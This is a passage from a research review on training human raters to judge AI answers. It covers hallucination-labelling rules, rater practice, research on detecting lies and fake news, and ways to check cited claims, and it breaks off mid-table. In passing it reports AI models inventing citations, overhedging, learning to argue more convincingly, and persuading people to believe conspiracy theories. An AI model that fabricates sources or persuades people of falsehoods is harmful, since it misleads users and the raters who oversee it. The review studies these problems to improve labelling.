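A more recent set of guidelines distinguishes fabrication from wrong answers given with doubt. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to build systems that detect invented claims in Arabic answers. One of its datasets, HalluScore, contains 14,059 answers from 17 models to 827 questions. Two raters labelled a fabricated or unsupported claim as a hallucination if the model presented it as fact. They labelled an incorrect answer as an ordinary error if the model expressed hesitation or said it didn't know.

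The HalluScore raters agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 to 0.98 across the models (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, they had verified answers and supporting evidence in front of them. Hosking and colleagues' crowd raters, who had to look facts up themselves, reached only 0.64 on factual errors. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the verified answers. Still, the HalluScore result shows only that two people can apply this distinction consistently once they know the truth, not that they can find the truth themselves. A programme could therefore teach the ranking with the facts supplied, then teach checking as a separate skill.

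Raters for the competition's other dataset, HalluTruthQA, followed a stricter rule. They labelled the whole answer as hallucinated if it contained one false or unsupported claim, such as a wrong date or citation, and the published rule makes no exception for claims expressed with doubt. An invented lichen paper introduced with "it might be" would count as an error in HalluScore but apparently as a hallucination in HalluTruthQA.

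Alansari and colleagues combined the two datasets to train and develop detection systems. On new questions, the winning system scored 94.13 on the mixed development data but 77.17 on a final test drawn entirely from HalluScore. A score of 50 is equivalent to guessing, and 100 is perfect. The organisers attribute such drops to HalluScore's harder questions, which probably explain much of the difference, but the change of definition may also have contributed. A developer who merges preference labels from several programmes should check whether the raters in each programme used the same rule for hedged errors.

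Agreement also fell as the categories became finer. On HalluTruthQA, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 for the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 for the narrow type. Raters who must sort answers into five types will probably agree less often than HalluScore's raters, who used two types.

### Running a practice session

In *Teaching raters to see*, Setnik, Park and colleagues (2026) tested a course that a labelling programme could adapt. They trained three experienced health-care educators to score a conversational technique that instructors use when discussing a medical simulation with trainees. The raters began with isolated parts of a conversation, moved on to full recordings, and finally discussed their disagreements with experts.

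The trainer would start a session for preference raters by defining "claim", "hedge", "abstention" and "invention", and would then present the five-answer ranking and the rules for disputed cases.

Graded examples of all five types come next, with the verified facts beside each one. Inventions need especially clear examples, since Gorman and colleagues found that training helped raters most in identifying low performance. The trainer could show single citations before full answers. Setnik and colleagues used isolated audio clips in this way to stop a general impression of the speaker from affecting the scores. A well-written answer could similarly make preference raters less critical of the citation inside it.

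Raters then judge new pairs alone before discussing them, so the trainer can see who has understood the standard. For each pair, they record whether the cited paper exists, whether each answer expresses doubt about it, and which answer is better. A rater who gets the first two right but the third wrong needs more practice with the ranking, while one who misreads the supplied facts needs different help.

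The fourth step is to compare each judgement with a reference score. In Setnik and colleagues' course, software did this immediately, gave a short reason for the experts' rating and let the rater try again. This part took about two hours and needed no expert in the room.

The reason matters because raters have to apply it to new cases. *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* (Attali, 2020) reports two experiments on explained feedback with newly trained raters of test answers. Some raters received no feedback. Others received it immediately on about a quarter of the answers, either as a written explanation of the correct score or as a structured form listing the answer's strengths and weaknesses. Feedback made raters more accurate, and the form worked at least as well as the written explanation. For the lichen pair, a form could state that the journal's table of contents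 doesn't list the paper, that the answer expresses no doubt, and that an abstention is therefore better.

Attali also proposed producing feedback more cheaply by summarising the scores and explanations that other raters give during their normal work. This could backfire if the raters share a bias. For example, if most of them prefer invented citations, newcomers would learn that preference from the summary. The factual part of the feedback should therefore come from a checked source, and the ranking should come from the written standard.

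The last step is to test raters on new items without feedback. Setnik and colleagues had their raters score 22 recordings, 17 from real training sessions and five made to fill gaps in the range of quality. Experts then led a discussion of the recordings the raters disagreed on most. The experts asked whether raters had noticed different words, applied different criteria or drawn the line between two grades in different places. The group reached consensus on 20 of the 22.

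The scores are only weak evidence that the course worked. Agreement with the experts rose from 0.59 (where 1 is perfect) in one round of ratings to 0.66 in the next, but there were only three trainees and they took no test before training. The researchers also reused recordings between training and assessment, so some of the agreement may come from the trainees remembering the recordings. A labelling programme should test its raters on questions and sources they haven't seen before.

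The test needs a reference score because trainees can agree with one another without having learned the standard. One trainee's ratings correlated at 0.51 and 0.70 with the other two trainees' but at only 0.26 and 0.24 with the two experts'. A programme that checked only agreement among raters might have passed this person.

#### How to divide the time

Most of the session should probably go to practice. In McCusker and Hauenstein's 2017 experiment, *Rater training*, practice and feedback improved accuracy, while the training content improved only agreement.

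A labelling programme still needs the definitions. Most people already have a fair idea of what good work looks like, so training content about job performance may have little to correct, but preference raters may arrive with part of the developer's ranking reversed. They might work out the right order from feedback alone, but telling them takes a few minutes. Spending an hour on the explanation and ten minutes on practice would be a mistake, though.

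### Teaching raters to reward every hedge

A badly designed session can replace one bias with another. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it listed several factors and said there was no way to predict the result accurately, although the researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode.

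The researchers suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about the limits of one's knowledge. Raters may then have favoured outputs that hedged, and so taught the reward model to favour them too. The evidence is thin, because the researchers picked the examples by hand, didn't count how often the model hedged, and didn't test a different instruction. But the explanation is plausible, and the same thing could easily happen in a practice session.

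If every practice pair matched an honest abstention with an invented citation, the feedback would reward raters for always choosing the less confident answer, and they would do the same on questions the model can answer.

A trainer can prevent this by using every possible pairing of the five answers equally often. There are ten, shown here by their ranks.

| Better answer | Pairs | Score from always choosing the more doubtful answer |
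|---|---|---|
| The less doubtful one | 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3 | 0 out of 4 |
| The more doubtful one | 2 and 5, 3 and 4, 3 and 5, 4 and 5 | 4 out of 4 |
| Both equally doubtful | 1 and 5, 2 and 4 | 1 out of 2 on average, by guessing |

A rater who always chooses the more doubtful answer, or always the more confident one, would score 50% on average, the same as guessing. Answers 1 and 2 should use a widely published fact, such as the hash of "hello", so that the hedge is unnecessary.

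The trainer should also report scores for the first two groups of pairs separately. Two raters could both score 70% overall but need opposite feedback, because one misses inventions and the other rejects correct answers.

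## Whether people can learn to recognise false statements from the text

In a practice session the trainer can supply the verified facts, but in ordinary work raters often have only the answer. Looking up every claim is slow, so a labelling programme would save a lot of time if raters could learn to spot fabricated claims by reading alone. Psychologists have tried to teach people to detect lies and false news. The training usually helps a little, but some of it also makes people doubt true statements.

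### Lie detection before and after training

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who judged whether others were lying, in real time and without aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 61% of truths but 47% of lies, so they leaned towards believing what they were told.

If we treat those averages as one typical judge's results, that judge's discrimination (d') is about 0.20. In the break-even calculation, raters started with a d' of about 1.12 and needed to reach 1.72. Raters with a d' of 0.20 would catch about 7% of inventions if they wrongly suspected 5% of true answers.

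Training makes people better at telling lies from truths, but not by much. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, pooled 30 studies that compared trained judges with an untrained control group. Training raised overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, which would make the average trained judge more accurate than about 63% of untrained ones. In the eleven studies that allowed separate estimates for lies and truths, accuracy rose by 0.42 standard deviations on lies and only 0.06 on truths.

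This asymmetry suggests that training somewhat improves people's ability to tell lies from truths, because greater suspicion alone would have made them worse at recognising truths. Suppose training raises the share of lies that the typical judge catches from 47% to 53%. If the judge had only become more suspicious, accuracy on truths would fall from 61% to about 55%. If accuracy on truths stayed at 61%, d' would rise from 0.20 to about 0.35. Hauch and colleagues' averages are closer to the second case.

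The results don't rule out a change in response bias as well. Better discrimination with no change in bias would normally improve accuracy on both lies and truths, but nearly all the gain here was on lies. Accuracy on truths may also have fallen in some studies, even though the average change was close to zero. Hauch and colleagues found that training people to look for signs of truth instead of deception increased only their accuracy on truths. The signs people learn to look for apparently affect which verdict they give more readily. Anyone who trains raters only on the signs of fabrication should therefore expect a shift towards doubt, and measure it.

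Training based on the content of what people said had larger effects than training based on body language, tone of voice or a mixture of channels, which had only small ones. This is mildly encouraging for preference work, where raters have only the text. Feedback also had only a small effect in these studies, but it has worked better in experiments on false news.

### Weak cues limit what training can add

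Untrained people are poor at detecting lies, perhaps because they look for the wrong signs. If so, a trainer could teach them the right ones. But it may instead be that lies and truths differ so little that even someone who used every sign correctly would often be wrong.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested these explanations by comparing the behaviour that makes people seem deceptive with the behaviour that actually accompanies deception. The first of its four meta-analyses covered 66 behavioural cues in 153 samples. People seemed deceptive mainly when they gave an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59) or ambivalence (0.49). Avoiding eye contact, which people often say is a sign of lying, was only weakly correlated with their judgements (0.15).

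Cues that made people seem deceptive also tended to be cues to actual deception, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 in two further analyses. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and that accuracy is low mainly because the cues are weak. They think increasing the behavioural differences between liars and truth-tellers would improve lie detection more easily than teaching judges which cues are valid.

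This is compatible with Hauch and colleagues' findings, since weak cues still leave room for a small gain, but it suggests that better courses will soon reach a limit. An honest statement such as "I could not confirm this" can also sound ambivalent and incompetent, the two impressions that people most associate with lying, whereas a complete invented citation gives neither. Hartwig and Bond studied human speakers, so applying this to raters and model answers is only a guess, but it would fit the dislike of hedges and refusals in preference studies.

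### The dispute over misinformation games

False news is a closer comparison than spoken lies, because people usually judge it from written text. The best-known training is *Bad News*, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes. The player runs a fake-news empire and gains followers by using six manipulation techniques: impersonating people, stirring up emotion, polarising audiences, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. The game is based on inoculation theory, the idea that exposure to a weakened form of a misleading argument helps people resist stronger versions later.

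In early evaluations, players rated the reliability of true and false headlines before and after the game. They rated the false headlines as less reliable afterwards, and researchers took this as a sign that the game worked. But players who had become suspicious of every headline would also have rated the false ones as less reliable.

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. It used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which compares how people rate true and false items at every possible cutoff on the rating scale. The area under the resulting curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Unlike d', this measure doesn't require assuming that doubtfulness follows two bell curves of equal width.

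When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart. Players called both kinds false more often. In one *Bad News* experiment with 1,216 players, the game changed their ability to tell true from false by 0.02 standard deviations and raised their tendency to call headlines false by 0.37.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting true information can be as harmful as believing false information. They compare someone who wrongly believes that 5G towers cause COVID-19 with someone who wrongly rejects the evidence for vaccines. They also cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information made people less likely to believe both true and false headlines. *Echoes of Doubt*, by Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, reports that information about generative AI similarly made news less believable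 in an experiment with 897 Canadian adults. A labelling programme that only warns raters how often models invent things might well make them less likely to believe true statements as well as false ones.

#### The case for the games

Proponents of inoculation have since published a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, using a method that also separates discrimination from response bias. It found that both games and videos consistently improved participants' ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical or more credulous overall.

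This is strong evidence against the claim that inoculation only makes people more suspicious. The sample is large, and the analysis uses the kind of measure the critics had asked for. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, an outside commentary on the dispute, Stafford praises the analysis for its open data and code and its preregistration (the researchers published their plan before running it). He writes that it made him think inoculation is more likely to work.

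Stafford's main concern is that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to recognise, pooling them would not remove it. He also points to a study by Hoes and colleagues that collected its own data and found more scepticism but no improvement in telling true from false.

Defenders of the games also argue that critics exaggerate the harm. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, ask whether someone whose rating of a true headline falls from 6.5 to 6 out of 7 really distrusts it. This is a fair point, and it partly applies to preference labels. A rater who becomes slightly less sure of a correct citation may still choose it over "I could not confirm this", but one who was already close to choosing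 the abstention may switch.

#### The Southampton replication

A study of 1,002 Indian participants by Iyengar and colleagues found one of the most favourable results for *Bad News*. Participants' discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations, even under ROC analysis. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier.

In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and the same headlines, but reversed the order of the two sets for about half of them. Discrimination did not improve, with an area under the curve of 0.73 before the game and 0.72 afterwards. The data were about ten times more likely if the game had no effect than if it had one. Response bias didn't change significantly across the whole sample either, so the experiment doesn't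 support the claim that the game makes people more suspicious.

The replication makes the earlier gain of 0.45 look doubtful. It is weaker evidence against Simchon and colleagues' conclusion, because Seabrooke and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.30 but not a much smaller one. Each test also contained only two true headlines and six false ones, so one familiar or odd true headline can greatly affect how sceptical a person seems. This may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

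Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, describe an independent analysis that could help settle the dispute. It pools individual participants' data on several kinds of training and warning. In June 2025 it covered 13 experiments, and they wrote that it was not yet clear whether such measures help people tell true information from false or just make them more sceptical.

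For now, inoculation can probably make people somewhat better at telling true news from false, but a game that shows players only the tricks of false news probably can't be relied on to do so. A labelling programme doesn't need to wait for a final answer, because adding practice with feedback seems to reduce the problem in dispute.

### What feedback adds

Leder and colleagues tested feedback in six experiments. The researchers included Roozenbeek and van der Linden, two of the leading proponents of the games, and they changed the games in response to the criticism about response bias.

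In the first experiment, 191 people played *Bad News* and then rated a new set of social media posts. Half of them, chosen at random, learned after each post whether it was misinformation, whether their rating was right, and which manipulation technique it used, if any. A week later, everyone rated the posts they had seen before the game. The feedback group's ratings of misinformation had fallen by 0.56 standard deviations more than the other group's, and their ratings of real news had risen by 1.03 standard deviations more.

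The second experiment tested the parts of the feedback separately. People who learned only whether each rating was right improved on both real news and misinformation. People who also had to name the manipulation technique improved on real news, but their ratings of misinformation were not significantly better than those of people given no feedback. Leder and colleagues suggest that trying to identify the technique may have distracted them from judging reliability. Telling a rater why an answer is wrong may still be useful, but making the rater classify the deception could waste effort.

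The other four experiments used people who had come to play the games online. The researchers switched the feedback on and off at different times rather than assigning players at random. The table shows how average ratings on a seven-point scale changed from before the game to after it. Good training should lower the ratings of misinformation without lowering those of real news.

| Game | Feedback | Players | Misinformation | Real news |
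|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmony Square* | No | 257 | −0.38 | −0.36 |
| *Harmony Square* | Yes | 302 | −0.19 | +0.77 |
| *Bad News*, first test | No | 960 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| *Bad News*, first test | Yes | 930 | −0.26 | +0.20 |
| *Bad News*, second test | Yes | 419 | −0.18 | +0.19 |
| *Bad News*, third test | Yes | 882 | −0.16 | +0.36 |

Without feedback, players of *Harmony Square* lowered their ratings of real news almost as much as their ratings of misinformation. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had described this pattern, and here the data come from the games' own supporters. With feedback, players trusted real news more than before and became slightly more doubtful of misinformation.

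The benefit came mainly from recognising true items. When players called a real headline misleading, the game told them not to be too sceptical: "sometimes a headline is just a headline". A labelling programme would lose this benefit if it told raters about the fabrications they missed but not the correct answers they rejected.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Under ROC analysis, discrimination improved by 0.39 standard deviations in *Harmony Square*, but by only 0.06 to 0.19 in the three tests of *Bad News*, and one of those results was not significant. Seabrooke and colleagues call the effects negligible. That seems fair for two of the *Bad News* tests but not for *Harmony Square*. Their table of past results covers only *Bad News*, so it leaves out the *Harmony Square* result. Leder and colleagues did not test the feedback without a game, so we can't tell from their experiments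 whether the game was necessary.

#### Learning from examples without rules

Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues (2026), in *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment*, dropped both the manipulation techniques and the story. They had two reasons to doubt that teaching people explicit signs of false news would work. First, reputable news often has the same features. For example, in one analysis of 141,208 headlines about COVID-19 from reputable sources, 52% evoked negative feelings. Second, people seldom use rules they can describe. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, participants told true headlines from false ones well above chance, but said they had used such a rule for only 6% of their judgements.

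The new training therefore used examples. Participants first studied 32 headlines labelled true or false, then classified another 32 and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They also wrote down what the true headlines had in common, what the false ones had in common, and how the two groups differed. Finally, they rated about 30 new headlines without feedback. The headlines had no named source, so participants couldn't just learn which outlets to trust.

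The table compares trained participants with control groups in the three experiments. The two score columns show the area under the curve, and the last two show effects in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Control | Trained | Gain in discrimination | Shift towards "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (214 people) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Second (483 people) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
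| Third (438 people) | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Combined | | | 0.24 | 0.43 |

In the second experiment, the gain in discrimination was not significant on this measure. The researchers suspect that the design discouraged participants, because the practice headlines became harder while a badge showed them how they were doing. In the third experiment, the headlines became easier instead, and the gain returned. The researchers had changed other details too, so the order may not fully explain the difference.

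Trained participants also gave more "false" verdicts. The researchers argue that this was mostly a by-product of better judgement. If false headlines become less believable to participants and true ones don't, participants tell the two apart better and their average rating falls. The first two experiments fit that account well. In the third, ratings of true headlines also fell significantly, though by less than those of false ones, so it seems likely that participants became somewhat more suspicious overall.

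A further test kept the headlines but removed the labels and feedback. Participants did not get better at telling true news from false, and they became more sceptical of both. Reading many doubtful items without learning which are true may therefore make people more suspicious, and most preference raters work in roughly this way.

Even the best of these gains would be too small for preference labelling. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, an increase from 0.74 to 0.78 raises d' by about 0.18, while the starting raters in the break-even calculation needed an increase of 0.60. Raters would still prefer an invented answer to an abstention about 64% of the time, similar to the earlier estimate for frame-of-reference training.

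The training takes only roughly 15 minutes, but its benefit may not last. When the researchers contacted participants from the second experiment again after a month, they found no remaining benefit. That experiment had the weakest immediate effect, so we can't infer much from it about how long the benefit of a stronger version would last.

### From lies and headlines to model answers

A person who lies usually knows the truth and has to hide it, which may affect how they speak. A language model that invents a citation need not be hiding anything. It can produce real and invented citations in the same way, by writing text that fits the question, so the wording need not differ between them. If human lies contain only weak cues, raters may find no cues at all in a fluent fabrication.

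False headlines are probably easier to recognise than invented citations on obscure topics. People who write false news often want to cause outrage or attract clicks, and anyone who follows the news may find the content implausible. An invented paper on lichen growth serves neither purpose, and its title can be as ordinary as a real one.

Some lessons from lie detection could do harm. Raters taught that truthful accounts contain more specific detail would favour a fabricated citation with two authors, a journal and a page range over an admission of doubt, which contains no detail.

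Many users think they can recognise fabrications by their poor quality. In the survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, and more than half of those people described poor content quality as the main sign. But participants could describe only the fabrications they had noticed, not those that read well and went unchecked, so the survey can't show that quality is a reliable guide.

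Without training, participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues could tell true answers from false ones to some extent. They could not have done this from the topic alone, because each question had both true and false answers. But the questions covered subjects such as health, law and finance, and participants may have recognised false answers because they knew something about the subject. Most raters could not rely on such knowledge to judge statements about lichen.

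#### Learning to recognise AI writing

People can learn from feedback to recognise some properties of AI-written text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants tried to tell which text was written by a person and which by an AI model. Those who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. Only the group without feedback had a cluster of people who were consistently wrong, presumably because they relied on a mistaken cue and never found out.

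This gain is easier to interpret than a higher rate of "false" verdicts, because participants had to decide which text was which and so could not improve by becoming more suspicious of everything. A labelling programme could use the same format and ask raters which of two citations is invented.

Recognising AI-written text is of little use for spotting fabrication, however. In a typical preference pair, AI models wrote both answers, and a model's true answers have the same style as its false ones. Raters who learned to distrust anything that sounds like AI would have reason to doubt both. The experiment shows that feedback can help people find a difference that exists in the text, but it doesn't show that true and invented claims differ in a similar way.

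The evidence from model answers so far suggests that any such difference is small. *Wrong with Confidence* found that tone separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.56. The untrained participants who rated headlines scored at least 0.70. The comparison is loose, because those participants could use the whole headline and anything they knew about the news, but it suggests that raters who rely on tone have much less information.

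#### What raters could still learn

Some fabricated answers contain visible faults, such as a self-contradiction, a citation to a paper published before its author was born, or a study that could not have produced the result it reports. Practice could help raters notice these faults, but the faults may become rarer as models learn from the raters' labels. The model in Wen and colleagues' experiment similarly learned to argue more convincingly.

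The topic of a question may be a better guide to whether the answer contains false claims than the text of the answer. *New sources of inaccuracy* notes that the rate of false claims varies greatly by topic, and cites a study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's references were invented when the questions concerned well-established science. At that rate, 1,000 references would include six invented ones. A rater who flagged 60% of invented references and 10% of real ones would catch about four of the six and wrongly flag about 99 real ones. On an obscure subject, such as lichen on one island's gravestones, invented references are probably much more common, so the same rater's flags would be correct far more often. Raters could therefore learn which questions deserve suspicion, although this wouldn't tell them whether a particular citation is real.

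Programmes might also make the difference between true and invented answers easier to see, as Hartwig and Bond recommend for lies, for example by asking the model the lichen question several times and showing raters all the citations. Raters would have strong reason for doubt if the model cited a different paper each time. Repeated citation of one paper would be weaker evidence that the paper exists, because a model can invent the same paper more than once.

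A labelling programme can run an inexpensive test of whether its raters can learn to recognise invented citations from the text alone. It would collect real and invented citations that one model produced for similar questions, let raters practise on some with feedback, and test them on the rest without letting them look anything up. If their scores stay near 0.5, which is chance, more practice in reading is unlikely to help, and the time would be better spent on checking citations. If their scores rise, the programme should repeat the test with each new model, because training on the raters' labels may have removed the clues they relied on.

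## Having raters check claims before they choose

A rater usually has to look outside the answer to check whether a cited paper exists. People can learn to do this, but the gains from training are moderate, and each check takes minutes of paid labelling time. Giving raters good evidence to consult probably helps more than teaching them to read answers more suspiciously.

### A procedure for one pair

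The rater settles the facts first and picks an answer last.

1. Mark the claims that decide the comparison, meaning those that would change the choice if they were false. For the lichen citation, these are that the paper exists and that it measured lichen growth on that island's gravestones. The page range can wait.
2. Look for each claim in an independent source, such as a library catalogue or the journal's table of contents. Another answer from the same model is not independent, and neither is a web page that copied one.
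3. Record each claim as supported, contradicted or not found, and note where the search took place.
4. Choose the better answer by applying the five-answer ranking.

A rater who chooses a response before checking claims may then look only for reasons to keep that choice. Checking first may also lead raters to give errors more weight when they choose, as it seemed to in Hosking and colleagues' study.

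Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues described a similar procedure for labelling 900 answers from three small models in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (October 2026). Raters picked out the specific claims in each answer, such as names and dates, and compared them with the dataset's answer key. They used Wikipedia or a web search only when the key didn't settle a claim. One false detail was enough to fail an answer, so "Paris, founded in 1887" failed when the question asked for the capital of France. "I am not sure" passed because it asserts nothing false.

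One rater labelled all 900 answers, and a second independently labelled 300 of them. The two raters agreed on 271 of the 300 (90.3%), for a kappa of 0.81.

This is good evidence that two people can apply the rule in the same way, but agreement sets only an upper limit on accuracy. There were two possible labels, so one rater must have been wrong on each of the 29 answers they disagreed about. Their average accuracy therefore can't exceed about 95%. It could be much lower, because they may have made the same mistake on any of the other 271. Both started from the same answer key, so an error in it could have misled them both.

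Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge that their labels contain errors. They also didn't log how often raters looked beyond the key, so we can infer little from their result about how well people check claims without one, as raters would have to do for the lichen question.

### When a search finds nothing

A failed search may mean that the paper doesn't exist or that the rater looked in the wrong place. Suppose half of the citations that models give for such questions are real, and a search never appears to confirm an invented one. If the search finds 90% of the real papers, the probability that a citation it misses is invented is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If it finds only 30%, as might happen with an old journal that nobody has digitised, the probability is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.35), or about 59%.

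Raters should therefore look where the paper would have to appear if it were real. This is easy when an answer names a journal and a year, because the journal's table of contents for that year lists every paper. If the lichen paper isn't there, the rater can record the citation as contradicted, whereas a general web search that returns nothing only justifies recording it as "not found".

AI systems can also mistake unsupported claims for false ones. Valjakka and colleagues had seven AI models judge the same 900 answers. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the answer key contradicted or did not support. With that prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 answers that the main human rater had passed. It flagged 76 when the prompt distinguished between claims missing from the key and claims that contradicted it. Human raters who treated "not found" as "false" would probably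 also reject many correct answers, especially on obscure subjects.

Raters will not be able to settle every claim. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a large preference dataset and discarded any pair for which a rater could not determine the better answer. This keeps guesses out of the data, but it probably also removes many of the obscure questions on which models invent sources. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs would learn little about such questions.

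Telling raters to choose the abstention whenever they find nothing would keep those pairs, but in the example where a search finds only 30% of real papers, it would mislabel 41% of the unfound citations. A programme could instead send the pair to a specialist or to someone with access to a research library. If the claim is still unsettled, the rater should say so, and the developer should leave the pair out of training. To replace the excluded pairs, the developer can write equally obscure questions from documents it already holds, so that raters have a source to check.

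### Teaching people to check sources

Much of the research on teaching people to check information concerns lateral reading, a habit researchers observed in professional fact-checkers. The reader leaves an unfamiliar website to search for what others say about it, instead of studying the site closely. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* tested this in an urban school district by randomly assigning whole groups of students to the training or to ordinary lessons. Students who practised lateral reading became significantly better at judging the credibility of online material.

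Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, pooled 64 controlled studies of lateral reading and three other ways of teaching people to assess sources, with 17,120 participants. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations, and lateral reading had the largest effect, at 0.55. If skill follows a bell curve, that puts the average person trained in lateral reading ahead of about 71% of untrained people. The median course took 90 minutes, which would fit easily into a labelling programme.

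Training had a larger effect on how people searched (0.51) than on how well they judged credibility (0.29). Raters who have learned to search may therefore still misjudge what they find, which is a reason to have them practise the whole procedure with feedback. Courses that let people search the open internet did somewhat better than those without digital tools (0.55 against 0.38), although differences in what the courses taught may explain part of the gap.

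The true average may be lower. One correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects reduced the estimate from 0.42 to 0.36. Fendt and colleagues consider publication bias unlikely, but one of their checks suggests otherwise. In the data they analyzed, 51% of the results were statistically significant, compared with an estimated 16% across all the studies researchers ran. Results also varied so much that a new course could plausibly have an effect anywhere from −0.33 to 1.17.

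A large recent experiment was less encouraging. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) randomly assigned 2,666 German adults to training in lateral reading, training in how to search for a specific claim, or a control group. Both kinds of training slightly improved people's ability to tell trustworthy from untrustworthy information, but not all the gains were distinguishable from zero. Two weeks later, the trained groups were no longer distinguishable from the control group, which had also improved.

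The fading may matter less in preference labelling, because a labelling programme can require a recorded search for every deciding claim, whereas the German participants could choose whether to keep searching. Claim search is also closer to what the lichen rater needs than lateral reading, which helps someone decide whether to trust a known source. The rater first has to find out whether the source exists.

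### Evidence, AI explanations and experts

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of helping people check claims. Eighty crowdworkers, 16 in each condition, each judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. Some participants saw only the claim, some also saw ten passages that a search system retrieved from Wikipedia, and some saw an explanation by GPT-3.5, which had read the same passages. The table shows how often participants judged the claims correctly.

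| Help given | All claims | When GPT-3.5 was right | When GPT-3.5 was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | Not compared |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| AI explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

More time alone is unlikely to help raters much. The experiment had no time limit, yet participants with nothing to consult were right only 59% of the time. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had only three minutes, but they had a passage to read.

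The retrieved passages raised participants' accuracy from 59% to 73%, which is an increase in d' of about 0.77 if they leaned towards neither verdict. That is a larger gain than the starting raters in the break-even calculation needed, and far larger than the gain from training in reading headlines. But the comparison overstates the benefit of searching, because the system found the passages for the participants and Wikipedia contained the evidence for every claim. Real raters have to find their own sources, and some claims will have none online.

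AI explanations gave the same overall accuracy in less than half the time, but participants followed the AI's mistakes and did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it. Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed when to be careful.

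GPT-3.5 was right about 78% of the claims, and current models would do better. At the accuracy rates in the table, raters judge more accurately with explanations than with passages whenever the AI is right more than about 70% of the time, so AI help probably has a larger average advantage now. But the cases that matter here are obscure questions where other models also invent things, and an assistant is most likely to be wrong on those. If the assistant confirms an invented citation and raters catch it only 35% of the time, the invention would beat an abstention in about 65% of comparisons, under the assumptions of the break-even calculation.

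Si and colleagues tried two remedies. The first showed participants two AI arguments side by side, one that the claim was true and one that it was false. The second showed them the AI explanation together with the passages. Both reduced reliance on wrong explanations, but neither made people more accurate than the passages alone. A programme could therefore use AI to find candidate sources and have raters read them without seeing the AI's verdict, though this would give up some of the time that AI help saves.

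Newer models can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model instructed to argue either for or against it. The model substantially changed beliefs in both directions. Participants rated the model that argued for the conspiracy as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards. This was a harsher test than raters would face, since nobody would tell a labelling assistant to lie, but it suggests that raters shouldn't judge an assistant's reliability by how informative it seems. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs, which gives some support for having a second person review labels that rest on AI advice.

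Subject experts can also help in a different way. A botanist, for example, may know which journals published lichen studies in the 1970s and where to find them. But programmes don't always use expertise well. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes guidance under which contract workers were not to skip prompts outside their expertise, but were to rate the parts they understood and add a note. Such a worker could easily prefer a fluent citation that a botanist would question. If a programme lets raters pass on a question, it needs to send that question to someone better able to judge it.

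### What checking added to a reward model

Liu and colleagues tested whether better-informed labels produce a better reward model. The same raters labelled three sets of preference pairs under different conditions. For the first set, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For the second, they also had AI-written notes on the type of task, the qualities of a good answer and how to judge the pair. For the third, they followed the full protocol, which required them to check facts with a search engine and allowed them to use AI assistants, but they had to decide on the final label themselves.

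| How raters worked | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
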